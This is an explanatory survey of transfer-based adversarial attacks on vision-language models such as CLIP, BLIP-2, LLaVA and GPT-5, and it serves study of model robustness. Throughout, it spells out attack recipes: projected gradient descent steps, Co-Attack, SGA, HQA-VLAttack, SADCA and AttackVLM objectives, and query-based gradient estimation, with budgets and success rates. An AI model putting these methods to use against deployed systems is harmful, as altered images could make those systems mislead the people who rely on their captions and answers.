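# Transfer-based adversarial attacks on vision-language models

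## How an image altered to fool one model can fool another

A vision-language model takes in images and text, either to match them or to write text about an image. An adversarial attack changes the input slightly, so that the model's output is wrong but a person notices little or no difference. In a transfer-based attack, the attacker computes the change on an openly available model, called the surrogate, and then gives the altered image to a different model, called the victim, whose inner workings the attacker cannot inspect.

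Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, introduced an attack called AttackVLM and illustrated it with a computer-generated picture of an armchair shaped like an avocado. BLIP-2, a captioning model, described the original as "a stuffed chair in the shape of an avocado". The researchers chose a hand-drawn sketch of a Porsche 911 as their target and altered the picture within their usual limit of 8 levels per pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale. BLIP-2 then captioned it "a pencil drawing of sports car is shown". The researchers had computed a first version of the change on a surrogate model and then refined it by querying BLIP-2 repeatedly, so the attack did not rely on transfer alone.

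### Encoders, embeddings and three ways of using them

An encoder is the part of a model that turns an image or a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar content should give similar embeddings. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that an image and its caption get similar embeddings. The usual measure of similarity is cosine similarity, which is calculated by multiplying two embeddings entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by both embeddings' vector lengths. The result is 1 if the embeddings point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

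CLIP's scores between images and texts fall in a narrow part of that range, so a shift of 0.2 is large. With one version of CLIP, Zhao and colleagues measured an average score of 0.14 between photographs and unrelated sentences, and 0.31 between sentences and pictures an image generator had made from them.

*Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Zhang, Yi and Sang, 2022), which introduced the Co-Attack method, distinguishes aligned models from fused ones. Aligned models such as CLIP have only separate image and text encoders, while fused models such as ALBEF and TCL add an encoder that combines the two embeddings into one. This difference affects retrieval, the task of matching images with captions. CLIP ranks all candidates by cosine similarity, whereas ALBEF and TCL use cosine similarity only to draw up a shortlist, then score each shortlisted pair with the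 combining encoder. When an attacker alters an image to spoil CLIP's similarity scores, ALBEF therefore still applies a second scoring stage that the attack was not optimised against. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls such differences between architectures a major obstacle to transfer.

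To handle images, chatbots attach an image encoder to a language model. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, describe the typical design as having three parts. The encoder produces an embedding for each small patch of the image, a projector converts these into the format of the language model's word embeddings, and the language model writes the answer. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) uses a small network as the projector and trains only that part. The language model processes the converted patches as if they were words. Other designs connect the encoder to the language model differently. According to *Pretraining of Medical Visual Encoders Toward Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), BLIP-2 extracts and compresses the image features before passing them on, while Flamingo feeds them into several layers of the language model. In all these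 designs the language model works from the encoder's output, so corrupting the embeddings can corrupt the answer.

Developers also reuse encoders. The survey *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists CLIP, SigLIP and InternViT as the most popular, and all three are public. Developers who train their own encoders may still use a familiar method. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL's developers first trained its encoder with a CLIP-style objective, then trained the whole model together. An attacker who cannot inspect a chatbot may therefore still have access to an encoder closely related to the chatbot's own.

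### What the attacker knows, wants and may change

A threat model states the attacker's knowledge, goal and budget. Knowledge is white-box if the attacker has the model's weights and gradients, and black-box otherwise. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) separates black-box attacks into those that use the victim's numerical scores, those that use only its final decision, and transfer-based attacks, which need no contact with the victim while the attacker prepares the image. Yu and colleagues make the stricter assumption that the attacker obtains no outputs from the victim at all. In every transfer attack, the attacker has white-box access to the surrogate model.

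An attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular output and untargeted if any wrong output will do. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attack reaches its goal, but studies calculate it differently. Wang and colleagues count every altered image that the victim misclassifies. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, consider only images that already fooled the surrogate, so the same attack can have different success rates. An image has no single correct caption, so researchers either ask another model to judge the captions or report a CLIP score. For a targeted attack, this score is the similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the victim's answer and the attacker's chosen text.

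The perturbation budget, written ε, is the most that any pixel value may change. Zhang, Yi and Sang allowed 2 levels out of 255, AttackVLM allowed 8, and Wang and colleagues allowed 16 in their tests. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker may change all of them.

### Projected gradient descent

Most of these attacks compute the altered image by projected gradient descent. For a targeted attack, with the settings of Zhao and colleagues, it runs as follows:

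1. Compute the surrogate's embedding of the target, which can be a text or a picture.
2. Run the current image, at first the unaltered one, through the surrogate's image encoder and compute the cosine similarity between its embedding and the target's.
3. Compute the gradient of that similarity. This gives a slope for every pixel value: how much the score would rise if the value went up by one level.
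4. Raise each value by one level where the slope is positive and lower it by one level where the slope is negative.
5. Clip the result. Any value more than ε levels from its original goes back to that limit, and any value outside 0 to 255 goes back into range.
6. Repeat from step 2, 100 times in all.

Each round sets δ to clip(δ + α · sign(∇s)), where δ is the total change, s is the similarity and α is the step size. The clipping is the "projection" in the name. The slopes ∇s change with the image, so each round recomputes them. An untargeted attack runs the same loop but pushes the embedding away from that of the original image or its caption. None of the six steps uses the victim model.

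### Why small changes add up, and when they carry over

Changing each value by 2 levels can be enough because many small effects add up. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, one each for red, green and blue in every pixel. In an invented example, each value changes the surrogate's similarity score by only 0.000001 per level. If the attacker moves every value by 2 levels in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 150,528 × 2 × 0.000001, or about 0.30. On the CLIP scale above, that is more than the gap between an unrelated sentence and a fitting one. Random noise of the same strength would typically shift the score by only about 0.0008, because its ups and downs mostly cancel.

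*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the general form of this argument. If a model responds roughly linearly, the effect of a perturbation grows with the largest change allowed to any single input value, multiplied by the average slope and the number of input values. The effect can therefore grow with the number of input values even if the limit on each change stays the same.

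A second model given the same image may have slopes that are equally large but do not all match the first model's in sign. If the signs agree on 60% of the values, those values push the score up and the other 40% push it down, so the net shift is 20% of the original, about 0.06. At 50% agreement, the two groups cancel and the attack does not transfer. Below 50%, the attack would lower the score. A larger budget can make up for a poor match, but it makes the change more visible. At 60% agreement, the attacker would need 10 levels to shift the second model's score by 0.30.

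Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the corresponding formula for a budget on the overall length of the perturbation. To a first approximation, the rise in the victim's loss (its measure of error) equals the budget, times the size of the victim's gradient, times the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's. In the invented example that cosine is 0.2. A victim with larger gradients is therefore easier to attack whatever the surrogate, and the best surrogate for a given victim is the one whose gradients point most nearly the same way. Demontis and colleagues tested this on digit, malware and face classifiers, which are far simpler than today's models, but Yu and colleagues (2026) still build on gradient alignment.

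An attack can succeed even when the gradient it uses only partly matches the target model's. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) took an image classifier's own gradient, kept a random 20% of the signs and replaced the rest with random signs, which left about 60% correct. A single step with a per-pixel budget of 0.05, or about 13 of 255 levels, still caused errors on more than 60% of 1,000 images. This attack was untargeted, and pushing an image into any wrong class is easier than steering a caption to a chosen sentence.

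Two separately trained models may have similar slopes because, as Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, models trained on the same task learn similar functions. They conceded that this did not explain every shared mistake. Many vision-language models also share an encoder or a training recipe, which is a further reason for similar slopes. Zhang, Bai and colleagues measured how much this sharing helps attacks transfer to LLaVA, an open chatbot-style model that uses the CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder. They counted an attack as successful when a judge model classified LLaVA's caption as no longer fitting the original image, and they kept the average budget at 8 levels.

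| Surrogate encoder | Relation to LLaVA's encoder | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | the same | 55.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | another CLIP version | 36.6% |
| SigLIP | different model, also trained on image-text pairs | 34.2% |
| DINOv2 | trained on images without captions | 19.6% |

Success falls as the surrogate grows less like the victim, as the formula predicts. Even with the same encoder that LLaVA uses (first row), the attack failed on almost half the images. A change in the embedding still has to pass through the projector and the language model and alter the text. Zhang, Bai and colleagues compared the fifth of image patches that matter most to the CLIP encoder with the fifth that matter most to LLaVA. Of all the patches in either set, 11% were in both, about what two random selections would give. An attack that concentrates on the patches the encoder weights most heavily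 can therefore make much of its change in regions that hardly affect the answer.

### Overfitting the surrogate

A perturbation can overfit its surrogate, just as a model can overfit its training data by learning quirks that do not hold elsewhere. Other models are likely to share the surrogate's slopes that reflect the content of the image, but some slopes are peculiar to the surrogate. Projected gradient descent exploits both kinds because both raise the surrogate's score.

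Wang and colleagues tested transfer between image classifiers by computing perturbations on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and applying them to ViT, a transformer. A one-step attack caused errors on 49.2% of images on ResNet-50 and 11.9% on ViT. The basic ten-step attack, which optimises the perturbation further, caused errors on 99.6% of images on ResNet-50 but only 7.5% on ViT.

More steps do not always have this effect. When Wang and colleagues added momentum, which carries the direction of earlier steps into later ones, the ten-step attack stayed at 99.9% on ResNet-50 and rose to 14.5% on ViT. Attackers can also resize and pad the image at random before each gradient computation, a remedy that Gu and colleagues trace to work from 2019. The perturbation then has to work on many versions of the image, so it cannot depend on one exact arrangement of pixels. Using several surrogates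 at once also helps, because the quirks of any one then affect the perturbation less.

Yu and colleagues looked for the same problem in vision-language models. They computed perturbations on inputs with almost no content, either random noise or the average of all images in a dataset, and added them to real pictures. The perturbations still worked on the CLIP surrogate. They transferred fairly well to a second CLIP model with a different type of image encoder, but were less effective on ALBEF and TCL. Because the inputs had so little content, the perturbations must have mostly exploited features of the surrogate and similar models. Their attack estimates this model-specific component and subtracts it from the gradient at each step.

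### Transfer and queries

A query-based attack avoids the mismatch by estimating the victim model's own gradient from its outputs. The simplest method changes one input value at a time and measures how the output changes. Ilyas and colleagues calculated that this would take 268,204 queries to estimate a single gradient for a standard image classifier with 268,203 input values. Better estimators need far fewer. In the group's 2018 tests, the leading earlier method averaged 1,735 queries per successful attack and failed on 22.2% of images, while their own averaged 1,117 and failed on 4.6%.

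To get this accuracy, the attacker has to query the victim model hundreds or thousands of times with nearly identical pictures, which costs money and gives the model's operator a chance to notice. In a pure transfer attack, the attacker finishes the image before the victim has processed anything, and can send the same file to any number of victims. The two methods also combine well, since a transferred image is a better starting point for queries than a clean one. Zhao and colleagues made the armchair picture this way, using 100 slightly varied copies at each query step.

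## How Co-Attack and SGA disrupt image-text retrieval

Image-text retrieval includes two tasks. In text retrieval, the model ranks captions by how well they fit a given image. In image retrieval, it ranks images by how well they fit a given caption. Most attack studies use two public photograph collections, Flickr30K and MSCOCO, which have about five human-written captions per photograph. The Flickr30K test set contains 1,000 images and 5,000 captions.

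An attack achieves rank-1 success if the model ranks a wrong item first. In text retrieval, where the query is an image, the attack must keep all five of the image's captions out of first place. In image retrieval, each caption has only one right image. Rank-1 success is a lenient standard, because a right item may still rank second or third. *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports how often no right item remains in the top ten. Percentages below are rank-1 success rates for text retrieval on Flickr30K unless stated otherwise.

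In these studies the attacker may edit captions as well as images, usually changing at most one word per caption. The standard method for editing captions is BERT-Attack, from 2020. It hides each word in turn to find the one that most affects the surrogate's output, tries ten replacements predicted by the language model BERT, and keeps the most damaging one.

### Co-Attack: text first, then image

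Changing both the image and the text can work less well than changing only one. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced Co-Attack in 2022, give an example from visual entailment, the task of judging whether an image supports a sentence. Their altered image alone flipped ALBEF's answer from "entailment" to "contradiction", but the attack failed when they combined image and text changes computed independently. With CLIP, if the image and caption embeddings move in roughly the same direction, they stay close together and the model still matches them.

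Co-Attack therefore computes the changes in sequence. It starts with the text because words are harder to optimise: an attacker cannot nudge a word by a small amount, only try replacements and compare the results. With the altered caption t′ fixed, projected gradient descent then searches for the altered image v′ that maximises

D(I(v′), I(v)) + 3 · D(I(v′), T(t′))

Here I and T are CLIP's image and text encoders, v is the original image, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, used to measure how much two embeddings differ. The left-hand term pushes the image away from its original embedding, and the right-hand term pushes it away from the altered caption. For ALBEF and TCL, which merge the two inputs, Co-Attack instead pushes the combined embedding of the altered pair away from that of the original pair.

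Zhang and colleagues compared Co-Attack with separate changes to image and text in the white-box setting, where each pixel could change by at most 2 levels. Against CLIP-ViT, the CLIP version whose image encoder is a vision transformer, separate changes succeeded in 64.0% of cases and Co-Attack in 73.8%. The gain was larger by the stricter top-ten standard, from 52.9% to 74.9%. Co-Attack helped less against ALBEF, where success rose from 65.7% to 70.6% on Flickr30K but fell slightly on MSCOCO, from 60.5% to 58.8%. Coordinating the image and text changes therefore does not reliably help, even when the attacker has the victim model's gradients.

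### Why Co-Attack transfers badly

A year later, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-level Guidance Attack*, tested how well such attacks carry over to other models. With ALBEF as the surrogate and the same budgets, Co-Attack succeeded in 77.2% of cases on ALBEF itself and 15.2% on TCL. TCL has the same architecture as ALBEF and differs only in its training objectives. Coordination even did some harm here, since separate changes reached 17.6% on TCL. (Rates from the two studies are not comparable. For Co-Attack on CLIP-ViT, Lu and colleagues report 93.3%, against 73.8% in the original study.)

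The researchers traced many of the failures to the other captions. Co-Attack pushes an image away from a single caption, but four more describe the same photograph. On ALBEF, 80.6% of the altered images no longer matched any of their captions. When the researchers gave those images to TCL, about half (50.5%) matched a caption that the attack had not used. The damage to the caption it had used carried over better. Of the images that stopped matching this caption on ALBEF, 40.5% also failed to match it on TCL. An attack that uses only one caption thus depends on how the surrogate arranges the other four around it, and TCL arranges them differently.

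### SGA's three steps

Lu and colleagues proposed Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA) as a remedy. It works on all of an image's captions at once. Here, cos denotes cosine similarity, v is the original image, and t₁ to t₅ are its captions.

1. Change one word in each caption so that the caption moves away from the image. Each altered caption tᵢ′ is the one that minimises cos(T(tᵢ′), I(v)).
2. Change the image so that it moves away from all the altered captions, at five sizes from half to one and a half times the original. The altered image v′ minimises the sum of cos(T(tᵢ′), I(v′ resized to s)) over every caption i and every size s. With five captions and five sizes, each gradient combines 25 similarities.
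3. Change the caption again, this time against the altered image. The final caption t′ minimises cos(T(t′), I(v′)).

The image step uses ten rounds of projected gradient descent, which change each pixel value by half an intensity level per round and by at most 2 levels in total. When attacks made on ALBEF were tested on TCL, SGA succeeded in 45.4% of cases, three times Co-Attack's rate.

Further tests by the same researchers suggest that the neglected captions explain only part of this gain. The full method had a 45.9% success rate on TCL. Using one caption instead of five lowered the rate to 40.0%, and adding a second caption recovered nearly all of the difference. Using a single image size lowered it to 34.0%, so resizing contributed about twice as much as the extra captions. That was still more than double Co-Attack's rate, so something else in the design must matter too. One possible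 reason is that SGA compares the image directly with caption embeddings, whereas Co-Attack worked on ALBEF's combined embedding. The order of the steps barely mattered, since starting and ending with the image gave 45.8%. An extra round of image and text changes raised the rate to 48.4% but took twice the computation.

The altered images also impaired image captioning, a task for which the researchers had not optimised them. They tested BLIP on MSCOCO images altered on ALBEF, using CIDEr, which measures how closely generated captions agree with human-written ones. BLIP's score fell from 133.3 on the original images to 125.5 under Co-Attack and 116.0 under SGA. Errors in the image embedding therefore affect generated text, but even SGA's 13% reduction left most of the caption quality intact.

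### How much of the effect comes from the words

SGA's advantage is much smaller when the victim differs more from the surrogate. The table breaks down Lu and colleagues' results by what the attacker changes, always with ALBEF as the surrogate.

| Change | Success on TCL | Success on CLIP-ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Image only, basic attack | 3.1% | 9.0% |
| One word only, BERT-Attack | 12.6% | 29.3% |
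| Both, computed separately | 17.6% | 31.2% |
| Co-Attack, both | 15.2% | 23.6% |
| SGA, image only | 21.2% | 10.9% |
| SGA, one word only | 12.6% | 27.2% |
| SGA, both | 45.4% | 33.4% |

On TCL, SGA's image change has a real effect, and the success rate of the image and text changes together exceeds the sum of their separate rates. On CLIP-ViT, a one-word edit alone comes within about four percentage points of the full attack's success rate. In image retrieval, SGA has no advantage over changing the image and text separately. It succeeded in 44.2% of cases, compared with 45.2% for the separate changes and 43.2% for the word edit alone.

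The success of the word edits also hardly depends on the surrogate. Against CLIP-ViT, BERT-Attack succeeded in 29.3% of cases when it chose the words with ALBEF, 29.7% with TCL, 27.1% with CLIP-CNN (a CLIP version with a convolutional image encoder) and 28.3% with CLIP-ViT itself. Full access to the victim therefore gave the attacker no advantage. For image perturbations, by contrast, the match between the two models' gradients decides whether the attack transfers. The success of the word edits seems to reflect a general sensitivity of CLIP to the loss of an important word, and the natural baseline for this would be a randomly chosen replacement.

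Counting such edits as successes is also a problem because BERT picks words that fit the sentence, whether or not they keep its meaning. *HQA-VLAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "I ___ you", where such a model may predict either "love" or "hate". If the new word makes the caption false, ranking it lower is correct, but the attack is still counted as a success.

Assuming that the attacker can edit text also limits where the results apply. Someone who uploads a captioned photograph to a searchable collection controls both the image and the caption, but someone who searches with an image controls only that image, since the captions belong to whoever runs the collection. In Liu and colleagues' formal definition for text retrieval, the victim searches a set of altered captions with an altered image, so the attacker must have edited the stored captions too. For an attacker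 who controls only the query image, the relevant SGA figures are the image-only ones, 21.2% on TCL and 10.9% on CLIP-ViT.

### Do standard image tricks help?

Lu and colleagues added momentum and random resizing, which help attacks on image classifiers transfer, to the earlier retrieval attacks. The results were mixed, though they concluded that these techniques bring minimal improvement. When Co-Attack transferred from ALBEF to TCL, momentum raised its success rate from 15.2% to 25.4%. Momentum added only about one point on CLIP-ViT, however, and lowered the white-box success rate from 77.2% to 64.9%. Adding it to an attack that changes images and text separately made transfer worse on every victim model.

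Li and colleagues found the opposite in 2026. They combined SGA with SIA, a 2023 technique that divides the image into blocks and transforms each one at random, and they let each pixel value change by up to 8 levels instead of 2. The success rate rose from 87.9% to 94.1% for attacks transferred from ALBEF to TCL, and from 22.4% to 44.9% for the harder transfer from CLIP-ViT to ALBEF. Using 50 optimisation steps instead of ten raised the rate on TCL to 99.4% with the transformations, but lowered it to 84.2% without them, the usual sign of overfitting to the surrogate.

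The two studies used different budgets, base attacks and techniques, so they do not directly contradict each other. But the general claim that image transformations do little for retrieval attacks no longer holds. SGA itself varies the input in much the same way by using five image sizes, which accounted for about 12 points of its success rate on TCL.

### Retrieval attacks in 2026

Three attacks from 2026 build on SGA. HQA-VLAttack, by Liu and colleagues, keeps SGA's budgets of 2 pixel levels and one word, so the results of the two attacks are directly comparable. When the attacks transfer from ALBEF to TCL, HQA-VLAttack raises the success rate from SGA's 45.4% to 73.0% in text retrieval and from 55.3% to 77.6% in image retrieval.

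SGA lowers an image's similarity to its own captions, but Liu and colleagues found that similarity to unrelated captions falls as well, so a correct caption can still rank first. HQA-VLAttack's main change is to pull the image toward unrelated captions while pushing it away from its own, with each of its own captions given ten times the weight of an unrelated one. It also prepares a better starting image by moving the features in every encoder layer away from their original values, with more weight on the layers that most resemble the final one. For the text, it draws replacements from word vectors designed to keep synonyms apart from antonyms, and uses BERT's suggestions only for words without such a vector. This should make fewer captions false, but it also lets the attacker try every synonym above a similarity threshold instead of a list of ten, so part of the gain may come from a wider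 choice of words. HQA-VLAttack's images are more effective too, lowering BLIP's CIDEr score to 104.6, compared with 116.0 under SGA.

SADCA, the attack by Li and colleagues, also pulls toward 20 randomly chosen mismatched examples. SGA keeps its first set of altered captions and optimises the image once, whereas SADCA alternates between text and image for five rounds, so that each change responds to the latest version of the other. At every image step it also crops, rotates or brightens copies of the image and joins captions in pairs, so that the perturbation has to work against more varied content. With a budget of 8 levels and one word, SADCA succeeds in 98.5% of cases when transferred from ALBEF to TCL. This is weak evidence for the new design, because SGA with SIA and 50 steps reaches 99.4% at the same budget. The gap is much larger on CLIP-ViT, where SADCA reaches 81.1% and the strengthened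 SGA 49.8%.

The bias correction by Yu and colleagues combines the ordinary gradient g with a reference gradient r, which comes from a perturbation trained on an almost contentless image. The corrected direction is

g − 0.9 · c · r, with c = max(g · r, 0) / ‖r‖²

This removes 90% of the part of g that points along r, and leaves g unchanged where the two point in opposing directions. With 8 levels, eight steps and one word, the attack succeeds in 97.7% of cases from ALBEF to TCL and 70.1% from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, counting only queries that the victim answered correctly before the attack. The correction lowers the success rate between closely related models. From TCL to ALBEF, the attack succeeds in 93.4% of cases, compared with 98.7% for SA-AET, a 2025 attack without the correction. A plausible reason is that some of what the method treats as specific to the surrogate is shared by both models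 and useful to the attacker.

| Attack | Pixel budget | ALBEF to TCL | ALBEF to CLIP-ViT | CIDEr of BLIP's captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 2 levels | 45.4% | 33.4% | 116.0 |
| HQA-VLAttack | 2 levels | 73.0% | 52.2% | 104.6 |
| SGA | 8 levels | 87.9% | 36.7% | 91.4 |
| Bias correction | 8 levels | 97.7% | 70.1% | 56.3 |
| SADCA | 8 levels | 98.5% | 81.1% | 50.3 |

Much of the apparent progress on TCL since 2023 comes from the larger budget, which nearly doubled SGA's success on TCL without any change of method. The same increase in budget added only three points on CLIP-ViT, which suggests that CLIP-ViT's gradients have little in common with ALBEF's. The 2026 gains on CLIP-ViT are therefore better evidence of improved transfer, and they are far too large for the older one-word edits to explain. But they shrink under the stricter standard, with SADCA pushing the right captions out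 of CLIP-ViT's top ten in 55.1% of cases.

Li and colleagues also tested their altered pairs on chatbots, with a yes-or-no question about whether the picture showed what the caption described. GPT-5's failure rate rose from 23.9% on unaltered pairs to 78.6% on altered ones. Because the question contained the altered caption, some of the "no" answers may have been correct. The captioning results avoid this ambiguity, since BLIP receives only the image. SADCA lowered BLIP's CIDEr score by 62%, from 133.3 to 50.3, whereas SGA lowered it by 13% in 2023 with a quarter of the pixel budget.

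## How AttackVLM steers captions and answers toward a chosen text

AttackVLM, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to make the victim model write a text that the attacker chose in advance. This is harder than the retrieval attacks, which only had to make the victim wrong. The attacker may change the image but not the question, and so cannot use the one-word edits that explain much of the success in retrieval.

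In one example, the researchers altered a picture of a monkey holding a lightsaber, using the target text "An astronaut riding a horse in the sky." MiniGPT-4, an open chatbot-style model, described the altered picture as an astronaut riding a horse at night, with stars and a comet in the background. When the researchers asked how the picture would make people feel, the model's answer was again about the astronaut. They picked this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the attack works.

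### Matching a text or matching a picture

AttackVLM has two ways of computing the altered image v′ on a surrogate. Here t* is the target text, G(t*) is a picture that an image generator makes from it, and I and T are the surrogate's image and text encoders.

- Text matching maximises cos(I(v′), T(t*)).
- Picture matching maximises cos(I(v′), I(G(t*))).

Both use projected gradient descent with 100 steps and a budget of 8 levels. Picture matching needs the generator's output but not its gradients, so a commercial image service would also work. Zhao and colleagues used a generated picture because earlier research had suggested that vision-language models may treat a sentence as a bag of words, which would make the similarity between an image and a sentence an unreliable guide.

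The AttackVLM paper first measured how well each method worked on the surrogate itself, using 50,000 ImageNet photographs, each paired with a random MS-COCO caption as the target. On CLIP ViT-B/32, picture matching raised the average similarity between image and target text from 0.142 to 0.302, and text matching raised it to 0.570. The pictures generated from the target texts scored only 0.313. Images made by text matching thus scored far higher than pictures that actually show the target, which suggests that they exploit peculiarities of the surrogate.

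The results on other models support this suspicion. Zhao and colleagues again used ImageNet photographs and random MS-COCO captions, and by default asked each victim model "what is the content of this image?" They measured the CLIP score between the answer and the target text, averaged over five CLIP text encoders. This score compares two texts, so its scale differs from the one above. Answers about the unaltered photographs score between 0.39 and 0.46, even though they are unrelated to the target.

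| Victim | Original image | Text matching | Picture matching | Picture matching plus queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | – | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | – | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 |

(The published text-matching scores for BLIP and BLIP-2 are identical for every text encoder, which points to a copying error, so the table omits them.)

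Text matching clearly beats the other method on the surrogate but does worse on every victim with usable figures. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. But the difference is substantial only on UniDiffuser and MiniGPT-4. On LLaVA and Img2Prompt, neither method scored much higher than an unaltered photograph.

The large differences between victims are hard to interpret because Zhao and colleagues do not list the surrogate used for each one. In their appendix, they mention CLIP ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 only as examples. They also name BLIP as both a surrogate and a victim, so BLIP's high score may come partly from an attack computed on BLIP itself.

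### What the queries add

The last column of the table is no longer pure transfer. The attacker starts from the picture-matched image, adds random noise to make 100 copies, and sends them all to the victim. For each copy, the attacker compares the answer with the target text, using a CLIP text encoder. If s(v′) is the similarity for the current image and δₙ is the noise in copy n, the estimated gradient is

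(1 / Nσ) · Σ [s(v′ + σδₙ) − s(v′)] · δₙ, with N = 100 and σ = 8

The attack shifts the image toward noise that brought the answer closer to the target and away from noise that took it further away. It takes eight such steps, using about 800 queries per image, and keeps the total change to each pixel value within 8 levels.

On LLaVA, transfer raised the score by 0.012 and the queries raised it by a further 0.142. On Img2Prompt, the gains were 0.015 and 0.315. For these two models, nearly all of AttackVLM's effect came from access to the victim's answers. On BLIP and UniDiffuser, transfer added about 0.30 and the queries less than 0.10. The comparison favours the query step, because that step directly optimises the kind of similarity that the researchers report. The gains appear with all five text encoders, so the attack did not merely exploit one of them.

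### Why a CLIP score is not a success rate

An average CLIP score does not show how many answers reached the target. A moderate rise could mean that a few answers match it perfectly, or that all of them moved slightly away from the original content. Some answers also mix the original content with the target. Zhao and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to a painting of sunflowers that had been altered so that the victim model would describe a bird on a branch. At an intermediate noise level, the model answered "A red and black bird is sitting on top of a sunflower".

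*Chain of Attack* (Xie, Bie and colleagues, 2024; published at CVPR 2025) uses a language model such as GPT-4 to compare each answer with a description of the original image and with the target text. An answer similar to the target counts as a targeted success, while one that fits neither text counts only as fooling the victim model. The targeted success rate and the CLIP score can rank attacks differently. On the captioning model ViECap, text matching had a higher CLIP score than picture matching (0.770 against 0.754) but a lower targeted success rate (69.3% against 76.6%).

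Chain of Attack, the method in the same paper, combines pictures and texts. It represents an image x with caption c by a weighted sum of two embeddings:

F(x, c) = α · I(x) + (1 − α) · T(c)

At every step, an open captioning model describes the current altered image, and the attack recomputes F, the combined embedding of that image and its new caption. It then changes the image to move F toward the combined embedding of the target picture and target text, and away from that of the original image and its description. In one example, the first caption described a bird in a park and the last described two boys playing baseball. Gradients don't pass through the captions, so the captions can only influence which image change looks most useful.

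Xie and colleagues obtained the following results with CLIP ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, a budget of 8 levels and 100 steps. The last column counts every answer unrelated to the original image, including those that matched the target.

| Victim | Text matching, targeted | Picture matching, targeted | Chain of Attack, targeted | Chain of Attack, fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViECap | 69.3% | 76.6% | 98.4% | 99.5% |
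| SmallCap | 22.1% | 47.1% | 56.8% | 66.5% |
| UniDiffuser | 80.2% | 90.0% | 94.2% | 98.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 3.0% | 2.6% | 14.5% | 28.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 2.7% | 3.6% | 12.3% | 24.3% |

Picture matching beats text matching on four of the five victim models, which supports Zhao and colleagues' finding with a better measure. On the LLaVA models, about half of the answers that no longer described the original image also matched the target text, so an attacker who only wants a wrong description succeeds about twice as often as one who wants a particular description.

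Xie and colleagues conclude that models with more parameters are harder to attack, but their evidence that size itself matters is weak. The two LLaVA models differ by only two points in targeted success under Chain of Attack, and under picture matching the larger one is slightly more vulnerable. The big gap is between LLaVA and the smaller captioning models, which also differ from it in architecture and training.

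The improvement over AttackVLM depends partly on tuning that a real attacker could not do without access to the victim's answers. The reported results use a different value of α for each type of victim, chosen because it scored highest on that victim. On the smaller LLaVA model, the best value gave a CLIP score of 0.487, while the other four values tried gave 0.454 to 0.462. Picture matching scored 0.449 and the unaltered photographs 0.446.

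A larger perturbation budget did not solve the problem either. When Xie and colleagues allowed 32 levels instead of 8, the score on the smaller LLaVA model rose only from 0.487 to 0.493. This suggests that the perturbation changed the image in ways that affect the surrogate but have little effect on LLaVA's answers.

### Where the effect gets lost

Zhang, Bai and colleagues studied this problem for untargeted attacks in 2026. They divide transfer into two stages. The perturbation must first change the output of the victim's image encoder, and that change must then alter the generated text.

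Two victims in their tests, OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, use the same type of encoder as the surrogate, CLIP ViT-L/14, so the first stage should be fairly easy. Their best attack changed the caption enough for a judge model to reject it on 99.8% of images with OpenFlamingo but only 55.4% with LLaVA, so the parts behind the encoder must account for much of the difference. Success was lower on victims with other encoders: 41.2% on InternVL3, 39.0% on Qwen2.5-VL, 38.6% on BLIP-2 and 33.2% on Kimi-VL.

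The researchers argue that earlier attacks change the wrong parts of the image. A map of the patches that contribute most to CLIP's similarity between the image and a written caption is a better guide than the patches most important to the CLIP encoder alone. Of the patches in the top fifth of either this map or LLaVA's, 22% are in both, twice the share for the CLIP encoder alone. Hiding the patches on the caption-based map also removed more key words from the victim models' captions than hiding random patches. VT-Attack, the strongest earlier attack on most of the victim models, covered only 41% of the map's most relevant patches.

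Their remedy, Grounding-Driven Attack, first has GPT-4o write a short caption of the image. It then computes the map, gives every pixel a base allowance of 1.6 levels, and distributes the rest of the budget in proportion to relevance, so that the average is 8. The optimisation pushes the image away from its caption and its original patch embeddings, with an additional push on the patches that belong to each noun phrase.

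This makes the comparison with earlier attacks uneven, because they were limited to 8 levels, while Grounding-Driven Attack can exceed that in the most relevant regions. When the researchers gave every pixel the same budget, its success rate on LLaVA fell to 48.8%, compared with 46.0% for VT-Attack. On Qwen2.5-VL, the two attacks were nearly equal, at 31.2% and 31.4% respectively. Most of the advantage therefore comes from giving some regions a larger budget than others. This is still useful to an attacker, because the resulting images score about as high on visual similarity to the originals as those from other attacks.

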